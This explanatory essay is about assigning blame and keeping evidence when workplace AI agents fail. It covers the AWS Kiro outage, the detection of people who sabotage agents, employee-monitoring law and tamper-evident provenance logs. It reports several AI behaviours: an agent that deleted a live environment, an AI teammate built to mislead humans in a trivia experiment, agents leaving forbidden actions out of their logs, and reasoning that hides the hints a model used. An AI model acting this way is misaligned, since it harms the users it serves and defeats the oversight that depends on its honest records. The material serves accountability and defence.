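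If the explanation is right, a clerk who wants an agent to take the blame will find it harder to persuade an outside investigator than to persuade a colleague who shares responsibility for the failure, such as a manager who signs off the agent's orders. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports Wiles's advice that every agent should have a human owner who answers for its mistakes. Having an owner makes it harder for everyone to blame the software, but it could also create a moral crumple zone if the owner has no control over the agent's permissions or the records it reads.

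### The dispute over Amazon's Kiro

When an agent fails, the company that sells it may want to blame the user, while employees who dislike it may want to blame the software. Both interests were present in a dispute over Kiro, a coding agent made by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business.

In February 2026, the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* described a 13-hour interruption to an AWS system that customers use to examine their cloud costs. Four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let the AI tool Kiro make changes, and it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them, and the changes had not required a second person's approval, as they normally would.

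Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It described the event as extremely limited, affecting one service in one region, and said the same could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It had told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Afterwards, AWS introduced safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

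Gizmodo accepted that a person could have made the same error but objected that, in this case, an AI agent had made it.

The two accounts mostly agree that Kiro was involved, the engineer's permissions were too broad, and the safeguards were too weak. The misconfigured permissions explain why Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it chose to. If either narrower permissions or a better choice by Kiro would have prevented the outage, then the permissions and the choice were both causes, and "not AI" is too strong. Whether Kiro was at fault also depends on what its instructions required and whether it could have known that deleting the environment would interrupt a live service. Amazon's public reply includes neither the instructions nor a trace.

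The accounts differ more over a second incident. Employees told the Financial Times that another Amazon AI tool had been involved in an earlier outage. Amazon first told the newspaper that both incidents were user error and that the second hadn't affected a "customer facing AWS service". It later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". These statements are compatible if the event affected only a system outside AWS, but Amazon didn't explain in its reply what happened.

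Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. The evidence it could see depends on how it classifies incidents. If it files every incident in which an agent had too much access under "user error", then a is close to zero for those failures, and the agent will look safe however often they occur. The employees' accounts may be biased the other way. Some doubted that AI tools were useful for most of their work, and the company was closely tracking whether 80% of developers used AI for coding at least once a week. Neither side alleged that anyone had set Kiro up to fail.

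A similar dispute followed several outages of Amazon's retail website in March. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before a staff meeting about the incidents. The deletion may have been meant to conceal AI's role or to correct a mistake in a draft.

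Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon still called the cause "unrelated to AI" and said its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have. By Amazon's account, an outdated wiki page, an AI tool's inference, an engineer's decision and a weak safeguard all contributed. An incident form that allows only one cause would leave out three of these, so a company that wants to compare agents with people should let investigators record more than one.

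## Telling deliberate interference from honest mistakes

An incident form that allows several causes can list both the clerk's wrong count and the agent's skipped check, but it won't show whether the clerk typed 400 on purpose. An investigator has to establish that the count was wrong before asking why, and can usually infer intent only from a pattern across many entries.

### Finding the wrong input

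The basic method is to compare an entry with a record that its author can't edit, as in the provenance audit of scientific datasets. Some disagreement is normal because fitters take parts between the evening scan and the morning count, so the warehouse has to allow a margin. With a margin of five bearings, it would catch an entry of 400 when the scanner log shows 40, but it would never catch a clerk who overstated every count by four.

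A mismatch also shows only that at least one of the two records is wrong. A supervisor can find out which by personally counting 20 randomly chosen shelves each week, without telling the clerk which ones, and comparing the results with the clerk's entries. If five entries are wrong, the clerk's error rate is probably near 25%, although a sample that small is compatible with anything from about 9% to 49%. These counts take time, so most entries can be checked only against other fallible records.

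### Estimating how reliable each source is

In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate the reliability of several sources when nobody knows the right answers. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they wanted to recover patients' true responses from recorded ones. Researchers now use the method mainly to combine labels from online workers or AI models, so stock records fall outside its usual use.

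The method relies on the fact that accurate sources tend to agree with each other, while a source that is often wrong agrees less with all of them. Suppose the warehouse has three ways to tell whether a part is running short: the clerk's count, the scanner log and a scale under each bin. Over 200 checks, they agree this often.

| Pair of sources | Checks on which they agree | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
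| Scanner and scale | 172 | 86% |
| Scanner and clerk | 145 | 72.5% |
| Scale and clerk | 140 | 70% |

In the simplest version, each source is right with a fixed probability p, and its errors are independent of the others' errors. Two sources agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Now let c = 2p − 1, so that c is 1 for a source that is always right and 0 for one that guesses. Doubling the agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives c₁c₂. For the three pairs in the table, that is 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. Multiplying the two figures that involve the clerk and dividing by the one that doesn't makes the other sources cancel out:

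c² = 0.45 × 0.40 / 0.72 = 0.25

So c is 0.5 for the clerk, which means the clerk is right 75% of the time. The same calculation gives 95% for the scanner and 90% for the scale, all without anyone checking the shelves.

The warehouse can then use these figures to weigh conflicting reports. Each answer's probability is proportional to how common that answer is, multiplied by the probability of each source's report if that answer were true. Suppose the scanner indicates a shortage, but the clerk and the scale don't, and shortages are as common as adequate stock. The figure for a shortage is 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.25, or about 0.024, and the figure for adequate stock is 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.75, or about 0.034. A majority vote would favour adequate stock, but the calculation leaves a 41% chance of a shortage, which is a good reason to send someone to look.

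The full Dawid–Skene model gives each source a confusion matrix, a table of how often it reports each answer for each true answer. With two possible answers, this amounts to two accuracy rates per source, which *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022) calls sensitivity and specificity. These rates can distinguish a clerk who makes both kinds of error equally often from one whose errors only ever hide shortages, even if both are right 75% of the time. To estimate the matrices, a computer starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote. It calculates each source's error rates as if that guess were right, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the results settle. The final result may be better than nearby alternatives but not the best overall.

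The formula's weak point is its assumption that the sources are independent. If the clerk can edit the scale's readings and makes them match the typed counts every time, those two sources agree on 100% of checks, and each agrees with the scanner on 72.5%. The formula then rates the clerk and the scale as perfectly reliable and the scanner as right only 72.5% of the time, even though the scanner is the only source that wasn't falsified.

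*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) presents a method meant to find groups of sources that cooperate in giving false answers. It looks for sources whose agreement rates don't fit the mathematical structure that independent errors produce. The number of honest sources must exceed the square of the number of possible answers, which means at least five for a yes-or-no question, so a warehouse with three sources couldn't use the method. The method also only splits the sources into two groups, and to tell which group is honest, the investigator must already trust one source or assume that most are honest.

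Checking against known answers is a more practical safeguard. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) started from 400 items labelled by people to estimate the reliability of two language models. *VGGSounder* (2025), which concerns labels for video and sound, kept the answers to a trusted set of items fixed throughout the calculation. The supervisor's 20 shelves could serve as known answers in the same way, and would expose the clerk who edits the scale.

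The agent may also be a source of errors. *BayesPath* (2026) used a version of the method to identify, without any labels, the main errors an AI made in reading microscope slides, such as mistaking heart tissue for muscle. If the warehouse agent reads counts from photographs of handwritten sheets, some of the clerk's apparent errors could be the agent's.

### Whether the agent questions a claim

An agent can sometimes notice a wrong claim in its input without help, but whether it says so may depend on where the claim seems to come from. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested this with nine language models on arithmetic and logic problems. They put a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other conditions, they presented the same claim as a message from a user, the output of a tool or an entry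 in the system's memory.

Models flagged the wrong claim more often when it was labeled as coming from an external source. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and problem type, at least one such label significantly increased explicit correction, by 23 to 93 percentage points. The table shows how often four of the models explicitly rejected the claim in arithmetic problems.

| Model | Own reasoning only | User message | Tool output | Memory entry |
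|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |

To check whether repeating the claim helped simply by drawing attention to it, Chen and colleagues repeated it inside Qwen's own reasoning. The correction rate rose by only 6.7 percentage points. They counted a correction only when a model named and rejected the claim, but the models often reached the right answer without mentioning the error, and the labels made little difference to final answers. The tests used 30 problems per combination, all of them problems on which a model had already failed to correct itself, so the percentages don't show how often models miss errors in ordinary work.

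An agent may be more likely to accept a coworker's false claim if it has been told to trust the source. On problems that two of the models had originally solved correctly, they adopted an external false claim at most 3.3% of the time, whereas Qwen adopted one in its own reasoning 83% of the time. But adding one sentence that told Qwen to treat the memory as true and not verify it raised adoption from 3.3% to 70%. An employer could write something similar in good faith, such as an instruction that the stock table is authoritative.

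The models could also check these claims by redoing the sum or the logic. An agent can't calculate how many bearings are on a shelf, which may be why false facts succeeded so often in the tests with compliance documents. If the agent copies the count of 400 into its own reasoning, it may become less likely to question the number later, so its failure to object is poor evidence that the number looked plausible.

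### Patterns that suggest intent

A pattern among entries known to be wrong is evidence of intent only if deliberate interference would produce it more often than honest mistakes would. Many suspicious-looking patterns fail this test.

Errors that consistently favour one party may be a sign of deliberate interference. Random slips should make counts too high about as often as too low. If 18 of a clerk's 20 wrong stock counts are too high, chance would produce at least that many only about once in 5,000 sets of 20 errors, so something else is pushing the counts up. Overstated counts make the agent miss orders, which would suit a clerk who wanted it to fail. But the cause could be innocent, for example if the clerk counts parts at six and the night shift keeps taking them until seven. The investigator should check whether the clerk's interests also show in things the timing can't explain, such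 as which of the agent's failures the clerk reports.

Errors may also be more common in the agent's work. Suppose the clerk gets 12 of 200 counts wrong for parts that the agent orders, but only 3 of 200 for parts that a human buyer orders. The agent's parts may be small and hard to count, or the buyer may phone the clerk about odd numbers and get them corrected. The manager could swap a random half of the parts between the agent and the buyer. If errors become more common on the parts that move to the agent, the parts themselves are not the explanation.

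A clerk who doesn't know about the swap can't tell which parts are now the agent's, so errors that follow the agent after a secret swap probably come from how the agent or the buyer handles the counts. If the errors follow the agent only after the manager announces the swap, the clerk is responding to the agent in some way. That response might still be innocent, since a clerk who expects the agent to check the scanner log may take less care.

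A drop in errors under observation is weaker evidence of deliberate interference than it seems, because honest people also take more care when someone is watching. In Almog's experiment, workers with no apparent hostility to the AI relied on it less when an evaluator could see them using it. The evidence would be stronger if errors on the agent's parts stopped during announced checks and returned afterwards, while errors on the buyer's parts continued throughout.

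Concealment is often better evidence of deliberate interference than the error itself. An accidental extra zero can explain an entry of 400, but not why someone then changed the scanner log to match. The investigator still has to rule out the possibility that a colleague saw the mismatch and changed the wrong record while trying to fix it.

No study appears to have measured how common any of these patterns is among people who interfere with AI agents, so an investigator can rank them by strength but can't reliably quantify them.

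### Language models as detectors

Software could look for such patterns automatically. *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, 2026) reports the closest test, in which language models tried to detect a saboteur in a team. The saboteur was an AI, so the results don't directly show how well a model can detect a malicious person.

The data came from an experiment in *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), in which 25 teams, each made up of three people and an AI assistant, answered trivia questions over 25 rounds. The people decided how much weight to give each teammate's opinion, and the assistant only suggested answers. It was helpful for the first ten rounds. For the other 15, it used a model of how the people's trust changed to decide when to mislead them. Across all teams, it attacked in 260 of 375 possible rounds.

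The detectors received the team's chat, everyone's answers and the weights, but not the questions. The table shows their accuracy on sets with equal numbers of helpful and malicious samples, where guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | Ten rounds | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 82.0% | 82.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 69.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini after fine-tuning | not reported | 82.6% |
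| GPT-4o | 51.2% | not reported |

When the detectors saw only one round, every model without fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) labelled all rounds as normal and so missed every attack. Musaffar and colleagues call this a "benign bias". After fine-tuning on 50 rounds, GPT-4.1-mini caught every attack but also flagged about 18% of normal rounds. Requiring three flags before calling the assistant malicious gave the best overall accuracy, about 78%.

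Three flags may still be too few for anyone monitored over a long period. If an honest teammate had an independent 17.8% chance of a false flag in each round, they would have an 86% chance of at least one flag within ten rounds and a 26% chance of at least three. Over 25 rounds, the chance of at least three would rise to 85%. A company that kept a running total for each employee would eventually accuse almost everyone, so it should set the threshold as a proportion of the tasks checked.

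According to the paper's main text, the detectors could not see the correct answers, but the published prompt includes the correct option in each round's data. Seeing which answers are wrong would make a saboteur much easier to spot. In addition, all the helpful samples in the five- and ten-round sets came from the start of a game and all the malicious ones from later, so a fine-tuned detector could have learned to recognise late rounds instead of sabotage.

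The detectors date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better. But the task would be harder in a warehouse, because the assistant had a fixed strategy and sent no chat messages, whereas a clerk can give excuses, have a bad week or become hostile gradually. Musaffar and colleagues also warn that the detectors are not guaranteed to work against an adversary who tries to appear cooperative.

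### How many of the accused would be innocent

Even if a detector is accurate, most of the people it flags can be innocent when few people are guilty. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees and ten of them are interfering with its agents. A detector that flags 90% of those who interfere and 5% of those who don't will flag nine of the ten and about 50 of the 990 innocent employees. Only about 15% of the flagged employees will have interfered.

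A second signal can help a great deal if it is independent, meaning that innocent people who triggered the first signal are no more likely than other innocent people to trigger the second. If it is as accurate as the first and the firm acts only on employees who trigger both, about eight guilty employees and two or three innocent ones remain. The firm will miss two of the ten guilty employees instead of one, but about 77% of its suspicions will be right.

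The table shows how much these results depend on whether the two signals are independent and on how common interference is. In the overlapping case, half of the innocent people flagged by the first signal also trigger the second.

| Situation | Guilty people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal, 1% interfering | 9 | 50 | 15% |
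| Two independent signals, 1% interfering | 8 | 2–3 | 77% |
| Two overlapping signals, 1% interfering | 8 | 25 | 25% |
| One signal, 0.1% interfering | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| One signal, 10% interfering | 90 | 45 | 67% |

Evidence from two programs that both read the stock table is likely to overlap, because the same muddled delivery can affect both. An odd pattern of counts and an unexplained edit to the scanner log would be closer to independent evidence, unless the same muddle would cause both.

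Nobody knows which row of the table describes a real firm. A tenth of employees is roughly the upper estimate from Writer's 2025 survey, and the true share could be far smaller. The assumed 90% and 5% are also more favorable than the results of the trivia experiment. A flag is therefore much too weak to justify discipline, and a firm should treat it as a reason to check more records.

### CERT's pattern of insider sabotage

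A firm might try to improve on these odds by looking for warning signs in employees' behaviour. The best-known account of such signs is *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures* (2008), by Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak, who worked in the CERT programme. They drew on 49 sabotage cases, none involving an AI agent, from a study of incidents between 1996 and 2002, and modelled the 30 that had enough information.

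In the pattern they describe, an employee comes to expect something, such as a promotion, a bonus or free use of the company's systems. An event such as a reprimand or the arrival of a new supervisor then takes it away. The employee becomes disgruntled and behaves differently, for instance by arguing with colleagues or missing work. The employer may respond with sanctions, which stop some people and make others angrier. The employee then prepares an attack, often by creating a secret account, and carries it out.

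All 30 saboteurs had unmet expectations, and 97% had experienced at least one stressful event. Supervisors or coworkers had noticed worrying behaviour in 97% of cases. In 87%, the saboteur had taken technical steps beforehand that the organisation failed to detect, such as getting into coworkers' systems without permission. Moore and colleagues describe a "trust trap", in which managers who trust an employee monitor that person less, so they discover fewer warning signs and trust the employee more.

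These percentages describe known saboteurs, and there was no comparison group of honest employees. Suppose 30% of honest staff also have a stressful event in a given year. In the firm with 1,000 employees, checking for stressful events would flag all or nearly all of the ten saboteurs, along with about 297 innocent people. Moore and colleagues caution that their method doesn't let anyone generalise confidently to other cases. An instructor on CERT's courses likewise warns in TechTarget that an employee with one or even a few of these characteristics isn't necessarily a malicious insider.

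Some of the signs would also be unfair to use. The list of "personal predispositions" includes panic attacks and seizure disorders, and the stressful events include divorce and a death in the family. An employer who screened for these would mostly find people who were ill or grieving.

The typical saboteur in the study also differs from the warehouse clerk. Of the 49 saboteurs, 86% held technical jobs, and 59% were former employees when they attacked. A clerk can degrade an agent with the access that comes with the job, without a secret account. Two of CERT's findings still seem relevant. One technical warning sign was a failure to document systems or software, which resembles withholding knowledge at a handoff. In CERT's larger collection of incidents, Gardner and colleagues list modification of critical data as the most common method of sabotage, with 135 incidents, ahead of deletion with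 91. That collection includes only cases in which a court convicted the insider or found them liable, so it probably omits most small acts of interference.

### Fairness to monitored staff

Many employees object to any monitoring, and they have good reason to when false accusations are this likely. In a survey by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, fewer than one in five people said they would feel comfortable taking a job if they knew they would be monitored. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ICO releases guidance on employee monitoring* adds that excessive monitoring can harm workers' privacy and mental health.

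Monitoring might cause the behaviour it is supposed to detect, since the unmet expectations in CERT's cases included violations of privacy at work and restrictions on what employees could do online. Moore and colleagues still recommend monitoring, because the trust trap is also dangerous, but they advise employers to focus it on people who have already given cause for concern. They also suggest offering discontented employees help, such as counselling, before punishing them. These recommendations rest on expert opinion, because the case files rarely showed whether any countermeasure worked.

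A warehouse can avoid much of the harm by checking inputs before it investigates people. It can compare a random sample of everyone's counts with what is on the shelves, and correct the errors without guessing at anyone's motives. It needs to investigate an individual only if that person's errors persist after it has fixed the obvious causes.

The law in many countries limits what an employer may do next. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company had monitored and read an employee's electronic communications, then dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights found that the Romanian authorities had not adequately protected his private life. According to the Council of Europe's *Monitoring an employee's electronic communications amounted to a breach*, one reason was that the national courts had not determined whether he had received prior notice of the monitoring.

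Woods (2017), a law professor, lists the issues the court identified: whether the employer gave clear notice in advance, how intrusive the monitoring was, what justified it, whether a less intrusive method existed, what consequences it had for the employee, and whether safeguards were adequate. Employees should also be able to seek a remedy in their own country. Ropes & Gray's *The European Court of Human Rights sets out criteria for lawful monitoring* (2017) emphasises that notice alone is not enough, because the monitoring must also be proportionate.

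The UK regulator's guidance is more specific. ICO (2023) tells employers to explain how, how much and why they monitor workers, use the least intrusive means, and let workers see the personal information the monitoring produces if they ask. If monitoring is likely to put workers' rights at high risk, employers must assess its impact first. They should normally consult workers beforehand, according to the law firm Wiggin, and may monitor secretly only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspected crime or gross misconduct.

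In an example from the ICO's *Specific data protection considerations for different ways or methods of monitoring workers*, a recruitment agency suspects that staff are passing secrets to a competitor. It uses itemised call records to narrow down the suspects before it monitors anyone more closely. The warehouse could likewise check the stock table and scanner log it already has before it considers reading a clerk's messages.

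Privacy law can also limit how a company reuses existing records. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of personal data for purposes incompatible with the one it was collected for, and Gardner and colleagues note that this can affect insider-risk programmes. A company that keeps an agent's trace to fix software faults may not be allowed to use it to discipline a clerk, particularly if it never told staff that it might. In the US, privacy requirements are a "patchwork" of federal and state rules, so whether such use is allowed can depend on the state.

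Employers shouldn't act against anyone based on a detector's output alone. In 2023, Computer Weekly reported the ICO's position that UK law allowed employers to make solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects only in very limited circumstances. The UK has since revised this part of its law, but the base-rate calculation is reason enough to involve a person in the decision.

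The person who decides the case should not be someone whose own work is in question, such as the manager who told the agent to trust the stock table. Before deciding, they should show the clerk the disputed entries and the records that contradict them, and ask for an explanation. The clerk may know something that isn't in the records, for example that the night shift takes parts after the count. If that explains the entries, the warehouse should move the count to a later hour and remove the suspicion from the clerk's file.

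## Recording who supplied what to the agent

Suppose the clerk types 400 bearings into the stock table at 6:05 on Tuesday and the agent reads the table at 6:30. At 7:00 the clerk notices the mistake and changes the entry to 40. Because the agent read 400, the order goes out a day late and the assembly line stops. A manager who opens Tuesday's counts will see 40 and conclude that the agent overlooked the low stock. The clerk was only correcting a slip, but the change removed the evidence of what the agent read.

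To settle a dispute like this, a company needs a copy of each input as the agent received it, and a record of who supplied it and when.

### What to record

An agent's trace already holds part of this. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) lists four kinds of information in each step: the agent's internal reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action it took, and what it observed as a result. In the warehouse, the observations would include the number 400 but not the login used to enter it. The table lists what a fuller record would contain.

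| Item | Warehouse example | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Exact input and its version | Bearings entry, version 1: 400 | Whether the agent read 400 or the later 40 |
| Authenticated supplier | The clerk's own login | Which account supplied the number |
| Times of writing and reading | Written 6:05, read 6:30, corrected 7:00 | Whether the correction came in time |
| What the agent retrieved and what the model saw | Twelve notes found, five placed in the prompt | Whether the model had a warning in front of it |
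| Tool calls and their results | Read the stock table, sent 14 orders | What the agent did |
| Required checks | Comparison with scanner log: not run | Whether there was an agent fault |
| Human edits and overrides | Supervisor cut an order for belts from 200 to 20 | Who chose the final quantity |
| Versions of the model and its instructions | Instructions, version 12 | Whether someone had changed how the agent works |

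An agent's model may not see every document that a search retrieves. If a search returns twelve notes about a supplier, the surrounding software may pass only the first five to the model. If the ninth note mentions a closure, the model never sees it, but someone who checks only the log of search results could conclude that the agent ignored the closure.

A skipped check needs its own entry. If the trace contains no request to open the scanner log, either the agent didn't open it or the logging software failed to record the request. The software that starts the agent can remove this doubt by listing the required checks at the beginning of each run and, at the end, marking each one as done, failed or not run.

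Instructions need version numbers because somebody can change the agent's behaviour by editing them, without altering the stock data. A supervisor might add a sentence on Monday that calls the stock table authoritative, then delete it on Wednesday. The experiments on self-correction showed that one such sentence can make a model much more likely to accept a false claim. Anyone rerunning a task that failed on Tuesday will also need the version that was in force that day.

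Recording more text doesn't necessarily help. Huo and colleagues note that the trace of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), most of them irrelevant to any given failure. Raw logs are also flat text without a common format, so software can't easily follow an item from one step to the next.

### The warehouse as a provenance graph

In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, published *PROV-DM*, a general structure for records of this kind. It describes provenance in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a piece of data or a thing, such as a stock entry. An activity, such as typing a count, takes place over time and uses or produces entities. In PROV, an agent is a person, an organisation or a program that bears some responsibility for an activity or entity, so the clerk and the AI agent both qualify.

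Named relations link the three. The bearings dispute would produce these links, among others:

- Tuesday's order list *wasGeneratedBy* the ordering run at 6:30.
- The ordering run *wasAssociatedWith* the AI agent.
- The ordering run *used* version 1 of the bearings entry, which reads 400.
- Version 1 *wasGeneratedBy* a typing session at 6:05.
- The typing session *wasAssociatedWith* the clerk's login.
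- Version 2, which reads 40, *wasDerivedFrom* version 1.

Each link points from a result back to its source. An investigator can trace the order list that should have included bearings back to the ordering run, then to the 400 that the run used, and then to the login behind that number. Missing links are informative too. The ordering run has no *used* link to version 2, so the agent didn't overlook the 40. The run also has no link to the scanner log, so if the software records everything the agent reads, the agent must have skipped the comparison.

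Following the links the other way shows what needs repair. In the earlier example of a seal wrongly described as obsolete, the agent's saved summary *wasDerivedFrom* the shared page, and the draft budget *wasDerivedFrom* the summary. A search for everything derived from the false version of the page would find both the summary and the budget.

In PROV, "responsibility" has a very weak meaning. A link between an entry and the clerk's login shows only that the login was involved in producing the entry. An investigator still has to determine whether the clerk breached a duty, or meant to.

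### Formats for AI agents

PROV has no terms specific to prompts or language models. To fill this gap, *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) treats an AI agent as a type of PROV agent, each tool use and model call as an activity, and prompts and responses as entities. The record of a model call also includes the model's name, provider and settings. When a tool relies on a model's response, a *wasInformedBy* link connects the tool use to the model call, so an investigator can trace a result back through the response and the prompt to the original data.

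Souza and colleagues applied this to a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US. For each layer of a part, sensors report on the print, a physics model predicts the effects of possible adjustments, and another program scores them. An agent then sends the scores to GPT-4o and chooses an adjustment. Its choice informs the decision about the next layer, so one error can spread through a print with thousands of layers. A researcher can use the graph to find which data led to a bad decision, where that data came from, and which later layers it affected.

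The evaluation was preliminary. Souza and colleagues demonstrated the questions on one workflow, whose live connection between sensors and simulation was unfinished. They didn't test falsified sensor readings or measure whether the answers helped anybody find a fault faster. The software recorded only the agent's name and identifier, although the format has room for version details. For human edits, they point to PROV-DfA, an earlier extension that records what people do when they steer a workflow. A warehouse where supervisors change the agent's orders would need something like PROV-DfA as well as the agent records.

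Many companies are more likely to use OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that provides common formats for monitoring software. Its basic unit is the span, which records one operation and when it started and ended. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* cover calls to a model, and related conventions cover running an agent and its tools. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, successive versions have added details of tool calls, support for the Model Context Protocol (a common way to connect models to tools) and a span for retrieval. The warehouse could therefore record the search for supplier notes and the sending of an order in a format that other companies' software can read.

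The format is still changing. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved these conventions to their own repository in June 2026, labelled them "Development", and had not officially released them by 21 August. A company that expects to consult a trace years later should record which version the trace follows.

The conventions also leave out the contents of messages and tool results by default, because they may be private, and this is a more serious problem for settling disputes. A trace without contents would show that the agent read the stock table at 6:30, but not that the table listed 400. Even a full trace records only the agent's side. The clerk's login is in the stock database's history, so both systems need to record the same version number for the bearings entry before anyone can match the two records.

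### How hashes expose a later edit

Someone with access to a log in any of these formats could still alter it after a dispute begins. Engineers make such changes detectable with a hash function, which turns any data into a short code. The same data always gives the same code, even the smallest change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same code as the original. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64-character codes.

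In a hash chain, each entry's code also depends on the code of the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling and logging what agents may do, calculates the hash of entry *i* as

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁, i, eᵢ)

where hᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash and eᵢ is the new entry's content. The table shows a short chain with invented four-character hashes.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
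|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clerk's login enters 400 bearings | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Agent reads 400 bearings | 7c1e | b84a |
| 3 | Agent sends order list without bearings | b84a | 29f0 |

Suppose somebody changes the 400 in entry 1 to 40. Anyone who recalculates that entry's hash will get a different one, say e5d3, which doesn't match the stored 7c1e. The forger can replace the stored hash with e5d3, but entry 2 still lists 7c1e as the previous hash. Fixing that changes entry 2's hash, which then no longer matches the one recorded in entry 3, so the forger has to recalculate every hash to the end of the log. Deleting an entry from the middle leaves a gap in the numbering as well as a broken link.

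An administrator who can write to the whole log can recalculate every hash in seconds, and the new chain will look valid. To guard against this, the company has to keep a copy of the latest hash where the administrator can't change it. If an outside party received 29f0 at midnight, a chain rewritten the next day will no longer produce 29f0 at entry 3. *aiAuthZ* suggests sending the hash to a public log or to storage that prevents overwriting.

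*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise warns that others still have to trust a company that runs its own log. It proposes putting hashes on a blockchain and keeping sensitive contents off it. A blockchain isn't essential, though, because the company could email the hash to a staff representative every night. The hash would reveal nothing about the company's stock, and it would protect the clerk against a manager who wanted to plant a false entry under the clerk's name.

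An outside copy of the hash protects only the entries made before it was sent. If a company sends the hash every night at midnight, an administrator can rewrite Tuesday's entries until midnight that day, so a company that expects disputes should send it more often.

The company can use digital signatures to establish who made an entry, which a hash chain can't do. The clerk's account signs each entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An administrator who changes 40 to 400 can't produce a valid signature for the new entry without the clerk's private key. But stock software may hold its users' keys, and someone who controls the software could then sign as any of them. The company should keep the keys out of reach of whoever runs the log.

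Permanent logs also conflict with employees' right to have personal data deleted. *aiAuthZ* encrypts the contents of each entry and erases them when the retention period ends, but keeps the hashes. The chain can still pass its checks and show that a decision took place and what the outcome was. However, a hash hides very little when the item is short. Anyone could work out a stock count, for example, by hashing every number from 0 to 1,000 and looking for the match. Combining the count with a long random value before hashing, and later erasing both, prevents this.

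### What an intact record leaves open

A valid signature shows which account submitted a count, but not who entered it or whether it is correct. Warehouse staff may share a terminal that stays logged in for a whole shift because logging in again for every count is slow. Every entry then carries the signature of whoever logged in first, which makes a guess about who entered the count look like proof. Requiring a badge for each counting session would help, but people lend each other badges, so an investigator should still check who was on shift.

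Omissions are harder to detect than edits. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) argues that signatures and hash chains can't reveal omissions. An agent that takes a forbidden action and leaves it out of the log can produce the same log as an agent that never took the action. Every signature and hash is valid in both cases, so an auditor can't tell from the log which one occurred.

The paper also cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the agent software's own log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The test was small, but its result fits the argument. In the warehouse, the scanner system could keep its own list of requests to open the scanner log. If the agent's trace includes a comparison at 6:30 but the scanner system lists no request from that time, one of the two records is wrong.

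It is usually much easier to prove that something happened than that it didn't. A single authentic entry can prove that the agent opened the scanner log, but proving that nobody told the agent about a supplier's closure would take a complete record of every channel through which somebody could have told it.

An agent's own account of its actions is also weak evidence. It might write in its reasoning that the count "matches the scanner log" when it never opened the log, so it is better to rely on tool calls recorded by other software. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints about the answer to test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints it used only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may disclose more, but in the self-correction tests by Chen and colleagues, models also often avoided an error without mentioning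 it. An investigator can use the agent's explanation as a lead, then check whether changing the supposed cause changes the result.

### Data recorders for robots

Well before companies began to use AI agents, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) that robots and other autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. The recorder would continuously store a robot's sensor data and relevant internal state, so that investigators could find out how and why the robot had caused an accident.

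Winfield, Jirotka and several colleagues later drafted a framework for investigating accidents that involve social robots, such as those that help older people at home. In 2022 they published a first draft, for discussion, of an open standard for the recorder itself, which can be a device or software that securely records the robot's sensor data, movements and control decisions.

United Nations rules on automated lane keeping, adopted in 2020, require a car to record when the system turns on or off, when it asks the driver to take over, and when the driver overrides it. In a dispute, this record shows whether the driver or the system was in control at a given moment. A record of human overrides would likewise show whether a person or the warehouse agent decided a given order.

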